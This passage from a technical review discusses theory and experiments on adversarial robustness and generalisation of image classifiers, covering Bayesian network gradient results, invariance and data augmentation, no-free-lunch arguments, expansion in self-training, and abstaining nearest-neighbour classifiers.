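Some theorems assume infinitely many examples, which removes the need for these counts but still implies coverage. As a random training set grows, every region with positive probability eventually receives an example, so the set becomes a δ-cover of any bounded support, however small δ is.

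Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, prove that for a fully trained Bayesian network, in the limit of infinite width and infinite data, the average loss gradient is zero at almost every point of a smooth data manifold. The loss gradient is the direction in which a network's error grows fastest, and many attacks use it to decide how to change an input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, raising or lowering each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Where the average gradient is zero, these attacks have no direction to follow.

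The proof first shows that each network in the average has zero loss on the whole manifold, so its gradient has no component along the manifold. It then pairs each network that has a gradient perpendicular to the manifold with another that agrees with it on the manifold and has the opposite gradient. If the prior gives both the same probability, they get equal weight in the average and their gradients cancel.

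The first step of the argument depends on coverage. With a finite training set, one can only conclude that the loss is zero at the training examples. To extend this to every valid input, Carbone and colleagues use results on gradient descent that assume either the exact loss over the whole distribution or an endless supply of examples, each used only once. The first is equivalent to training on all the data at once, and the second eventually covers the data.

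The second step has a difficulty that Carbone and colleagues don't mention. The usual losses are smooth and never negative, so wherever such a loss is zero, its gradient is zero in every direction. Each network's loss gradient is then zero at every valid input, which leaves nothing for averaging to cancel. Averaging can still matter for the gradient of the network's *output*, which can be nonzero where the loss is zero.

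In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues describe the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture. They prove it for the network's average output when the data lie in a flat subspace, using the fact that infinitely wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes. The average output is then a weighted sum of functions centred on the training examples. Typically, each function depends on the input x only through its dot product with one training example. Moving x perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change any of these dot products to first order, so the average output has no slope in that direction.

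When the data manifold is flat and the network is infinitely wide, Bayesian averaging cancels the gradient perpendicular to the manifold for a training set of any size, even a single example. Melamed and colleagues found this kind of perpendicular slope in ordinary networks. Infinite data are needed only to remove the gradient along the manifold. Coverage therefore protects against errors on the manifold, while protection against small steps away from it comes from flatness and infinite width.

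On a curved manifold, the cancellation is not exact. Bortolussi and colleagues expect it to hold approximately if only nearby training examples influence the output, because a small enough piece of a smooth surface is almost flat. But this requires having training examples nearby, so coverage also matters for the perpendicular direction.

A small experiment supports the flat case. Networks with 512 hidden units learned a smooth function from data that lay on a line in a plane. The average slope perpendicular to the line was 0.013 for one Bayesian network and 0.12 for an ordinary one. The slopes along the line were about 1.2 and 1.5, as expected, since the function itself varies in that direction.

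Even where the theorem applies exactly, a zero gradient is a weak form of robustness, because the output can still change steeply a short distance from the valid input. An attack that starts from a random nearby point, or that doesn't use gradients, may find this change.

### Attacks on finite Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues also tested real Bayesian networks on handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel. A network trained with HMC kept 97 per cent accuracy under PGD and 96 per cent under FGSM. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by the same amount reduced accuracy to 85 per cent, so random noise did more damage than attacks designed to maximize it. They took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished, as the theorem predicts, but it could equally mean that the attacks were faulty.

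Feng and colleagues examined the code and found that it was. The attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. It also converted outputs into probabilities twice, and some outputs were so large that the computer rounded many gradients to zero. The corrected results are very different:

| Network | Attack | Reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
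|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Variational inference approximates the posterior with less computation. The corrected PGD attack also took 40 steps instead of 15, which may account for a small part of the difference. The corrected results show that these networks lacked whatever protection exists in the limit.

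Bortolussi and colleagues report that Bayesian neural networks also resisted an attack that doesn't need gradients. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because the attack estimates slopes by comparing outputs at nearby inputs. If the outputs are so extreme that they barely change, it may fail for the same reason a gradient-based attack would.

Nobody knows how much more data or width would be enough. Carbone and colleagues criticise Gal and Smith's conditions as hard to check, because doing so requires verifying that the network is invariant under all the symmetries of the data. Yet they acknowledge having no rigorous way to tell how close a network is to their own limit. Small measured gradients don't establish that it is close, since the faulty attack also produced small gradients.

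Newer tests support the same conclusion, though some are less demanding. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) applied FGSM to several kinds of network, with changes of up to 0.05. On handwritten digits, the Bayesian network was the most accurate under small changes, but its accuracy dropped sharply under larger ones. A vanishing gradient would produce an advantage under small changes, but a single-step attack is too weak to confirm it. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* develops stronger attacks that can steer any average over the posterior, including the uncertainty, or push the whole predicted distribution towards one the attacker chooses. These attacks require only sampling from the model's predictions, so an intractable posterior offers no protection.

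The limit theorems also don't cover invalid inputs, however much data there is. Feng and colleagues tested this by showing digit classifiers a mixture of digits and pictures of clothing, altering only the clothing to make the networks less uncertain about it. A perfect detector would reject all the clothing before any digits. On the measure from their other detection tests, where random rejection scores 50 per cent, all four Bayesian methods scored about 84 without the attack. When PGD was used to alter the clothing, HMC fell to 47 and the other three to between 15 and 20, so those three mostly rejected the digits and accepted the clothing.

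## Can transformations fill the gaps in a training set?

Random sampling can't cover a high-dimensional support with any practical number of samples. Transformations might fill some of the gaps, but only if the network is invariant to them. An engineer can build this invariance into the architecture, add transformed copies to the training data (augmentation), or hope that the network learns the symmetry from examples that happen to contain it. Only built-in invariance is certain to hold for inputs unlike the training data.

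### Building the invariance in

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, calculate how much a built-in invariance saves. They treat the valid inputs as a base set plus all its transformed copies, and bound the gap between a classifier's error rate on its training set and its error rate on new inputs. The bound requires that moving an input never moves the network's output by a greater distance, and that the network fits every training example with some minimum margin. With m training examples and K classes, the gap is at most

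√(2 ln 2 · K · N / m) + √(2 ln(1/η) / m)

with probability at least 1 − η. N is the number of balls it takes to cover the inputs, and their radius depends on the margin. For an ordinary classifier, the balls must cover all the valid inputs. For an invariant one, they need to cover only the base set, because one training example in a ball, or in any transformed copy of that ball, settles the answer for all of them.

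In one of their examples, the base set consists of four shapes on a 16-by-16 pixel grid: a cross, a circle, a corner and a curve. Each shape can be shifted in 256 ways if pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. The resulting 1,024 images form only four orbits, one for each shape. Counting orbits instead of images reduces N by a factor of 256 and the first term of the bound by a factor of 16.

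Counting random draws shows the reduction in examples more directly. If all 1,024 images are equally likely, it takes about 7,700 examples on average to see every image, but only about eight to see every shape. The bound gives far larger totals. If each shape is its own class, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 2,200 examples with the invariance and 570,000 without it. The ratio is therefore more informative than the totals, although it compares upper limits rather than measured errors.

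Invariance to a transformation doesn't reduce the number of images to cover if the transformation leaves those images unchanged, as a quarter-turn does with the cross and the circle. The full reduction also requires different transformations to produce copies that are far apart. Otherwise, one ball could cover several copies even without an invariant architecture.

Sokolić and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits in two, four or eight orientations, using between 1,000 and 50,000 training images. It predicted that an ordinary network's gap would be 1.4, 2 and 2.8 times that of a rotation-invariant one, respectively, and the measured ratios roughly agreed. The ordinary network did worse than predicted with little data and better with a lot, perhaps because it had learned some invariance.

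Continuous transformations can save more, because they reduce the dimension of the space to be covered. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, analyse a method that predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. They prove that the best achievable error, in the worst case, shrinks in proportion to

(V/n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

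where n is the number of examples and s is the smoothness of the function to be learned. V and d are the volume and dimension of the quotient space, in which each orbit counts as a single point.

A finite group of transformations leaves d unchanged and divides V by the number of transformations, so with 256 shifts, each example is as useful as 256 examples without them. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) had already derived this factor for finite groups acting on spheres, but only as the limit of the gain as the amount of data grows.

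For a continuous group, d equals the dimension of the manifold, minus the number of parameters of the group, plus the smallest number of those parameters that leave an input fixed. Rotations in 500 dimensions have 124,750 parameters, of which 124,251 leave a given point on the sphere fixed. The sphere has 499 dimensions, so d is 499 − 124,750 + 124,251 = 0. This agrees with the earlier result that one training point per sphere is enough.

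Familiar transformations of photographs remove far fewer dimensions. Shifting, rotating and resizing have four parameters in total. Suppose photographs filled a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, where 26 is the lowest estimate of ImageNet's dimension, and invariance reduced this to a 22-dimensional cube. By the grid formula, a cover with δ = 0.1 would then need about 10³⁰ examples instead of 4 × 10³⁶. That is more than two million times fewer, but still impossible to collect.

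A built-in invariance can also extend robustness from one input to its transformed copies. Suppose a network gives the same answer at every point within distance ρ of an input x, and is invariant to an invertible transformation t that preserves distances, such as a quarter-turn. Every point within ρ of t(x) is the transformed copy of a point within ρ of x, so the network gives that same answer there too. The network is therefore as robust at t(x) as at x. If t instead halves all distances, the guaranteed radius at t(x) is ρ/2.

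Architectures are often less invariant than people assume. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, but Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, show that this guarantees invariance to shifts only if the network ends by averaging its responses over all positions. A final layer with separate weights for each position removes the guarantee.

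Azulay and Weiss reported in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2019) that small shifts of an image could drastically change the predictions of standard networks. They traced part of the problem to layers that discard some positions, for example by keeping every second value, because shifting the image by one pixel changes which values are kept. Augmentation didn't solve the problem, because the networks' predictions became stable under shifts only for images very similar to typical training images.

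### Adding transformed copies

In their theory of learning under transformations, Shao, Montasser and Blum compare augmentation with the best possible use of knowledge of the transformations. The theory builds on the VC dimension of a set of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Without transformations, the number of examples needed for an error rate of e is roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by e.

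Shao and colleagues define two smaller dimensions. The VC dimension *across* orbits is defined using only sets in which each input comes from a different orbit. The VC dimension *of* orbits also requires each labelling to come from a classifier that gives the same label to everything in each of those orbits.

For example, take k upright photographs and their rotations through n angles. If the classifiers can label these nk images in every possible way, the ordinary VC dimension is nk, while the dimension across orbits and the dimension of orbits are both k. If instead every classifier gives an upright photograph and its upside-down copy different labels, the dimension across orbits is still k, but the dimension of orbits is zero because no classifier is invariant.

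Which dimension matters depends on how well the available classifiers suit the problem:

| Assumption about the available classifiers | Dimension that sets the best possible number of examples | Performance of augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| One is right on all valid inputs and all their copies | VC dimension of orbits | Better than ignoring the transformations, but may need as many examples as the dimension across orbits implies |
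| One is right on all valid inputs, but perhaps not on their copies | VC dimension across orbits | Can be worse than training without copies |
| Perhaps none is right on all valid inputs | VC dimension across orbits | Not optimal |

An example based on one of their proofs shows what augmentation misses even under the most favourable assumption. The inputs are the whole numbers from −200 to 200, except zero, and flipping the sign preserves the label. Each available classifier gives the label 1 to exactly 100 of the positive numbers and 0 to everything else. The true classifier is one of these, and the data contain only the 100 positive numbers that it labels 0.

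Suppose the training set contains 50 of those 100 numbers. Augmentation adds their negatives, which every classifier already labels 0, so the learner gains no information from them. It must still choose a classifier that gives the label 1 to 100 of the 150 positive numbers it hasn't seen. If it chooses at random, it gets on average two-thirds of the 50 unseen valid inputs wrong, an error rate of 33 per cent across all 100.

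A better method would choose a label that some available classifier could give to the whole orbit of the new input. No available classifier gives the label 1 to both a number and its negative, so the label must be 0. This method makes no mistakes and needs no examples. In general, the best method of Shao and colleagues uses the orbit of each test input, whereas augmentation uses only the orbits of training inputs.

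Augmentation can do harm when the best available classifier is right on valid inputs but wrong on their transformed copies. Suppose all photographs of land birds have land in the background and all photographs of water birds have water, and the transformation swaps the backgrounds. The only two classifiers available use the background alone. One is always right on the original photographs and the other is always wrong, so a single labelled photograph identifies the right one. After augmentation, each bird appears against both backgrounds with the same label. Each classifier is then wrong on exactly half of the training data, so there is no basis for choosing between them unless the original photographs are marked.

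A classifier that relies on the background has little use, and a modern network could learn to use the bird instead. The example is therefore less informative about large networks and mainly illustrates an assumption behind augmentation, that some available classifier can fit both the originals and the copies.

Practical results also support using transformations at test time. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) compares augmentation with an equivariant network, one whose internal representation changes predictably when the input is transformed. The equivariant network's final layer averages over the orbit to make the output invariant. When augmentation was used only during training, the augmented network never reached the target accuracy in settings where the equivariant network did. When it also averaged its predictions over the orbit of each test input, it matched the equivariant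 network exactly at every training-set size.

Averaging can take a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, Sokolić and colleagues averaged predictions over about 80 transformed versions of each test image, which raised accuracy from 93.65 to 94.26 per cent. Training the network with a penalty for giving an image and its transformed copy different outputs raised accuracy to 94.50 per cent without the extra computation. The penalty makes a network more nearly invariant, but doesn't guarantee that every copy gets the same output.

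### Learning a symmetry from other classes

A child who has turned toys in every direction can usually recognise an overturned chair. If networks could transfer a symmetry in this way, a training set would need to show it fully for only a few classes. Perin and Deny tested this on handwritten digits rotated through eight evenly spaced angles. The training set included nine digits at every angle, but never the tenth upright. They tested the networks on the missing upright images and repeated the experiment for each digit.

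The experiment used a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine them. All three were accurate on new images in the familiar poses but considerably less accurate on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but adding images at intermediate angles did, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

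Perin and Deny explain these results with a theory of infinitely wide networks. Training such a network amounts to kernel regression, in which the architecture determines a similarity score for every pair of images. They consider two classes with the same number of poses, arrange the images in a circle so that the classes alternate, and assume that similarity depends only on how far apart two images are on the circle. A Fourier transform then splits the similarities into frequencies, each with a strength λ. If one image is missing from the training set, the error on it is

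(1/λ for the highest frequency) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies).

The highest frequency matters because it alternates from one image to the next, as the labels do. Real digits don't fit this arrangement exactly, but the formula predicted the errors of several kinds of network well.

The smallest case has two digits in two poses each. Suppose each image has a similarity of 0.5 to its own digit in the other pose and 0.1 to each image of the other digit. The formula gives an error of 0.57. If the correct label is 1 and the wrong one is −1, the prediction is 0.43, which is correct. If we swap the two similarities, the error is 3.15 and the prediction is −2.15, which is wrong. The calculation doesn't use the fact that one pose is a rotation of the other. The network succeeds only if the missing image resembles the training images of its own digit more than those of the other digit.

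These networks therefore need closely spaced examples along each orbit, much as nearest neighbour does, whereas a theorem based on orbit coverage assumes that one example per orbit is enough. Perin and Deny acknowledge that their theory doesn't describe networks whose internal features change substantially during training, and they don't rule out that such networks could learn a symmetry on other data. In their tests, convolutional networks that averaged over all positions had remarkably low but nonzero errors on rotated digits, although nothing in their design makes them invariant to rotation.

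### Recent comparisons

There is less reason to build symmetry into a network when the training data already include every class in every pose, because an ordinary network gets the same knowledge through augmentation. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls this the sharpest objection to its own argument for equivariant networks.

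Experiments comparing augmentation with built-in equivariance have given mixed results. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) trained two versions of the same network to predict properties of small molecules, one with built-in equivariance and one with augmentation. The error of the equivariant version fell faster as the training set grew. But the augmented version was sometimes more accurate with little data, which is when built-in symmetry should help most. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) reviews earlier work with equally mixed results. One group found no advantage for equivariant networks in classifying images, while another found a large advantage in labelling regions of images on a sphere. Larger ordinary networks and more data reduced that advantage but didn't eliminate it.

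Developers of large scientific models have been moving towards augmentation because it is simpler and needs less computation. The best-known case is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Its second version had symmetry built in, and its third dropped that constraint. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) notes that the models in this trend are all transformers and deal with problems that have a small set of possible symmetries. It finds that transformers learn some of these symmetries efficiently, including invariance to angle-preserving transformations.

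Similar average accuracy doesn't establish the invariance that a robustness theorem needs. A network may classify most rotated copies correctly and still fail at one angle, which an attacker can look for. Direct measurements suggest that augmentation helps but doesn't ensure invariance. In *SEIS* (2026), training on stretched, rotated and shifted images raised a score for equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62. In the narrowest layer of a network that compresses an image and then expands it, a score for invariance rose from about 0.09 to 0.18.

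Averaging many networks may work better than training one. Perin and Deny cite recent proofs that ensembles trained on every transformed copy of the data become equivariant on average, even for inputs outside the training set. An idealised Bayesian network is also an average over many networks, so these proofs are encouraging for Gal and Smith's approach. But the designer must already know the symmetry to generate every transformed copy.

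### Too much invariance

A designer who chooses the transformations by hand can choose too many. If T contains all rotations, a single handwritten 6 appears to cover the 9s as well, because rotating a 6 by 180 degrees produces a 9. A rotation-invariant network must give both digits the same label. If the ten digits are equally common and every 9 is an upside-down 6, the network's accuracy can't exceed 90 per cent, however much data it is trained on.

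Tests on randomly rotated digits don't reveal this drawback, because an ordinary network can hardly tell a 6 from a 9 either once the images have lost their original orientation. The same ambiguity affects two of the ten digits in Perin and Deny's experiment. When upright 6s are missing from the training set, for example, it still contains upside-down 9s, which look much like 6s but are labeled 9.

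A wrong T also undermines the guarantee of accuracy that Gal and Smith derive from coverage. Suppose a network trained on 6s but no 9s confidently labels every 9 as a 6. By their definition, these 9s are adversarial if they lie far from the training data. But if T wrongly includes the half-turn, the augmented training set contains the 9s as rotated 6s, labelled 6. Coverage then seems to hold and the network's answers count as correct in the proof, but the conclusion about accuracy is false because the network mislabels every 9.

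Ambiguous images make it harder to say which transformations are correct. Shao and colleagues imagine a blurred image that is equally likely to show a car or a tree, and point out that rotating it might change these probabilities. For example, if upside-down trees are rarer than upside-down cars, a rotation changes the probabilities even though it never turns a car into a tree, so it fails Gal and Smith's requirement that transformations preserve label probabilities.

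Networks can also become too invariant unintentionally. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could replace the class-determining content of handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs without changing a network's internal activations. These images are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, because the correct label changes while the network's answer stays the same.

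Training for robustness can make a network more likely to ignore changes that alter an input's class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes small changes to digits that altered their class according to human judges. Some networks had been proven to give the same answer under any change of that size, so they were certain to keep the old label. The proofs were valid, but they covered a distance large enough to include digits of a different class.

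The concentric spheres are a simple example of the same problem. They are 0.3 apart, so a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere within 0.4 of the inner sphere must be wrong about some valid points on the outer one. A test that assumes labels never change within a distance of 0.4 would count those mistakes as correct.

### Transformations and perturbations

A classifier should ignore both the transformations that extend coverage and the perturbations available to an attacker. A transformation in T can move an input a long way without changing its label. For example, a quarter-turn can move a point on the inner sphere by 1.41, several times the gap between the spheres. A perturbation, by contrast, has to be small but can point in any direction, including off the data manifold.

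Like small rotations of a 6, perturbations can't be repeated without limit, because together they can change an input's class. Thirty steps of 0.01 can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, although each step is small enough for an attacker to use. If T contained every such step and all their combinations, the whole input space would be a single orbit, and every classifier invariant to T would assign the same class to every input.

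Adversarial training resembles augmentation with every point in a small ball around each example, but these changes don't form a group, so the theory of augmentation doesn't apply directly to robustness to perturbations. Shao and colleagues leave open how best to formulate guarantees for augmentation with sets of changes that aren't groups.

The two kinds of change are the same when the attacker can only apply transformations in T, such as image rotations. Such an attacker cannot change the output of a network that is exactly invariant to T. Invariance to T alone does not guarantee robustness against other attackers, as the earlier example of a rotation-invariant network on the spheres showed.

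## Is coverage necessary, or can other assumptions replace it?

Random sampling and familiar transformations cannot cover a support as varied as that of photographs, yet trained networks classify most new photographs correctly. Their accuracy must therefore depend on something other than coverage. Several theorems instead make assumptions about the classifier, the data distribution or which inputs the classifier may refuse to label.

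### Learning without assumptions

With n possible inputs and k labels, there are kⁿ ways to label all the inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that kⁿ⁻ᵐ of these labellings still fit a training set of m different examples. With ten inputs, two labels (cat and dog) and six examples, 16 labellings remain. Any unseen input is a cat in eight of them and a dog in the other eight, so either prediction is right in exactly half.

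By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner does better than chance on inputs outside its training set when its performance is averaged over all labellings. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that for every distribution on which a classifier does well, there is an inverse distribution on which it does badly.

The average in the no-free-lunch theorems gives equal weight to every labelling, including the vast majority that look like random noise. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, object to this weighting and argue for a universal preference for labellings with a short description. That preference is itself an assumption about the world. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes, more modestly, that any learner relying only on data must have a built-in bias towards some labellings.

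Invariance is one such bias. Suppose we know only that all inputs in an orbit share a label. If an orbit has no training example, its label could be anything without changing the training set. Orbit coverage, meaning at least one training example in every orbit, is therefore both necessary and sufficient to guarantee perfect clean accuracy. Replacing coverage with another assumption requires knowing more about the labels.

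### Restricting the classifier

If the ten inputs are in a row and the labels change at most once from left to right, from 0 to 1, only 11 labellings are possible instead of 1,024. If the training set contains inputs 1, 2 and 4 with the label 0 and inputs 7, 8 and 10 with the label 1, then input 3 must be a 0 and input 9 must be a 1. Only inputs 5 and 6 are uncertain, so gaps in the training set do harm only where the label changes.

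In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study a similar restriction in high dimensions. In their Gaussian model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus independent normal noise in each of d coordinates. The vector θ has length √d, and the noise's standard deviation σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

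With high probability, one training example is enough for a clean accuracy of at least 99 per cent. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a vector w, then labels each new input x with the sign of w·x. The class-dependent part of w·x is about d, while the noise contributes about σ²√d. The limit on σ keeps the noise smaller than the class-dependent part in any dimension.

For example, let d be 10,000 and σ be 5, and let every coordinate of θ be 1 or −1. The signal is 10,000 and the noise is typically about 2,600, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs. But two inputs of the same class are typically 707 apart, while the class centres are only 200 apart, so the training example is far from the inputs it helps to classify. No finite training set can be a δ-cover, because the support is the whole space. The class separation is also zero, because the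 two classes overlap.

Robust accuracy requires more examples. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, one example is enough only when ε is at most d^(−1/4)/4, or 0.025 in this case. For larger ε, up to 0.25, Schmidt and colleagues average n examples and prove that robust accuracy reaches 99 per cent if

n ≥ c₂ε²√d,

where c₂ is a constant. They also prove that no learning method can do much better. If θ is random and n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. A classifier that gives every input the same label does about as well.

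In the example with 10,000 dimensions, an attack with ε = 0.25 can shift w·x by about 10,200 when w comes from one example. This cancels the signal and leaves robust accuracy slightly below a half. When w is the average of five examples, the attack shifts w·x by only about 4,900, and the classifier makes almost no errors under attack. The number of examples needed for robustness grows only like the square root of the dimension, whereas the number needed for a δ-cover grows exponentially.

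The small numbers depend on knowing that the classes are two round clusters on either side of a flat boundary. The lower bound also applies to any problem that includes this one as a special case, because such a problem is at least as hard.

A second model in the same paper shows that the form of the classifier also matters. Each coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches the typical value for its class slightly more than half the time. Again, one example is enough for high clean accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more to be robust, up to roughly √d for the largest perturbations in the theorem. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 needs only one example to be robust, because rounding undoes every change smaller than 1.

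Handwritten digits resemble this model because most of their pixels are nearly black or white. Schmidt and colleagues found that rounding the pixels substantially reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. Rounding does not offer the same benefit for photographs. An adversarially trained network fitted CIFAR-10's training images even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was about 87 per cent without an attack and only 47 per cent under attack. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly.

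### Robust learning with any finite VC dimension

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that any set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension can be learned robustly, whatever changes the attacker can make to an input. The learner may have to output a classifier from outside the set. Their result doesn't require the training set to cover the support of the data distribution, because it allows a small probability of error. But their general bound on the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

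Allowing the classifier to reject perturbed inputs weakens the assumption but doesn't remove this growth. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) assumes that some classifier in the set labels every valid input correctly and either labels or rejects each perturbed copy correctly. With n examples, the robust error is then at most

(2ᵛ log n + log(1/η)) / n

with probability at least 1 − η. Here v is the VC dimension of a related set of functions, which record whether a classifier fails on an input or on its perturbed copy. For a bound of 1 per cent, ignoring the η term, v = 10 requires about 1.5 million examples and v = 20 about 2.3 billion. If the learner also sees the unlabelled test inputs before answering, the required number grows only linearly with the dimension.

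### Expansion

The number of labelled examples can also be small if each class is well connected, because labels can then spread from one input to similar ones. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) state this connectedness requirement as an expansion condition in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*.

For each input x, let B(x) contain every point within a small distance r of some augmented copy of x, such as a crop. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets B overlap. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains every neighbour of every input in V. A class with distribution Pᵢ satisfies (a, c)-expansion if

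Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c·Pᵢ(V), 1}

for every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a. In other words, taking the neighbourhood of any small part of the class multiplies its probability by at least c.

Suppose a class is spread evenly around a circle with a circumference of 1. With no augmentation and r = 0.01, two inputs are neighbours if they are at most 0.02 apart along the circle. An arc that contains 2 per cent of the class has a neighbourhood that contains 6 per cent, and scattered sets of the same size expand at least as much. The class therefore satisfies (0.02, 3)-expansion. Larger arcs expand by a smaller factor. For example, an arc that contains 50 per cent of the class has a neighbourhood that contains 54 per cent.

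Twenty evenly spaced training examples from this circle are 0.05 apart, so none has a neighbour in the training set, and no set of them expands at all. Wei and colleagues stress that expansion is a property of the population, meaning the whole data distribution, and they don't expect it to hold for the training set.

On a circle, 50 evenly spaced examples would be enough to connect the training set, but high-dimensional data would need far more. Wei and colleagues consider a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√d in each coordinate. With r = 1/(2√d), every set with up to half the probability expands by a factor of at least 1.5. In 10,000 dimensions, neighbours are at most 0.01 apart, but two random examples are typically 1.41 apart.

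Their main result concerns self-training, in which a first classifier gives provisional labels, called pseudolabels, to unlabelled inputs. A second classifier then learns from these pseudolabels, with a penalty for changing its prediction within B(x).

Suppose the second classifier repeats the first one's mistakes on some set V. Expansion implies that V has many neighbours with correct pseudolabels. If the second classifier gives neighbours the same answer, it must get those neighbours wrong too. It then contradicts more correct pseudolabels than it fits wrong ones, so repeating the mistakes makes its overall fit worse.

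If the second classifier minimises a suitable combination of misfit and inconsistency over the whole population, its error is at most

(2/(c − 1)) · (error of the first classifier) + (2c/(c − 1)) · μ.

Here μ is an upper limit on the share of inputs x for which B(x) includes a point with a different correct label. The theorem requires the first classifier to be wrong on less than a third of each class. It also requires sets up to the size of that classifier's errors to expand by a factor above 3. In the formula, c is the smaller of this expansion factor and 1 divided by the first classifier's highest error rate on any class.

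For example, if the first classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of each class, the expansion factor is 5, and μ is 0.1 per cent, then the second classifier's error is at most 5.25 per cent. With a factor of 9, the bound falls to about 2.7 per cent. With a factor of 3, the bound's first term equals the original error, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

The result also applies to robustness. If a classifier labels x correctly and gives the same label throughout B(x), it correctly labels every perturbation of x up to size r. Its robust error at size r is therefore at most its ordinary error plus the share of inputs x for which its label varies within B(x).

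To apply the theorem to a finite training set, Wei and colleagues use a bound on how well a network's consistency carries over to new inputs. The bound requires the network to fit its training data with a wide margin, so that small disturbances in its layers don't change its predictions. The number of unlabelled examples needed then depends polynomially on quantities such as this margin. Nearest neighbour couldn't use expansion in the same way, because labels would have to spread through the training examples themselves. The theorem therefore replaces coverage with two assumptions, one about the population and one about how networks generalise.

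Checking expansion requires access to the whole distribution, so Wei and colleagues used the image generator BigGAN. They trained a classifier on its images in ten broad classes, and it misclassified 6.26 per cent of new ones. They then took 200 other generated images per class and searched the generator's output for images similar to each that the classifier got wrong. They found one within a distance of 19.765 for 20 per cent of the starting images.

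The set of errors therefore expands by a factor of about 3.2, just above the 3 that the theorem requires. If every relevant set expanded by that factor, the theorem would limit the error after self-training to 5.7 per cent plus 2.9μ. The actual error was 4.31 per cent. But the theorem requires expansion for every small set, and the experiment covered only one classifier's errors. The distance is also fairly large, corresponding to a root-mean-square change of about 0.09 in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Wei and colleagues give 0.024 per pixel, which appears to be an average squared change.

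Self-training can also work when the theorem doesn't apply. A classifier trained on MNIST digits scored 57.3 per cent on a version with coloured backgrounds, so it misclassified more than a third of at least one class. Self-training with the full set of techniques in the paper raised its accuracy to 93.8 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, the same approach raised accuracy only from 35.8 to 46.8 per cent.

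### Rejecting distant inputs

A classifier that can abstain doesn't need to generalise to every input. Balcan and colleagues measured how often a nearest-neighbour classifier must abstain to be robust, when it rejects any input farther than a threshold τ from its nearest training example. Their method can also delete training examples that lie too close to examples of another class.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 against the attacker from their proofs. In this test, the attacker could move an image's internal representation only along one random line. An ordinary linear classifier failed on every image. The results below are for a network that learned its representation using labels.

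| Threshold τ | Deletes examples closer to another class than | Robust error | Abstentions on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No deletion | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| 2 | No deletion | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Abstaining on a few per cent of ordinary images removed most of the errors. This result doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who can make any pixel change up to a fixed size, since such an attacker may be able to choose the direction in which the representation moves.

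The guarantee of robustness against the random-line attacker doesn't require coverage, but the guarantee of few abstentions requires mass coverage, measured in the representation instead of the original image. This second guarantee assumes that a limited number of balls of radius τ/2 contain nearly all of each class, and that each ball is probable enough to receive a training example.

The condition is demanding. With m examples and n numbers per representation, each ball must have a probability of at least a constant times (n log m)/m, plus a smaller term. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and each representation has 512 numbers, so if the constant is 1, every ball must contain at least 11 per cent of the data, which is more than any of the ten classes contains. The measured abstention rates were still low, so the method works under a much weaker condition than the proof assumes.

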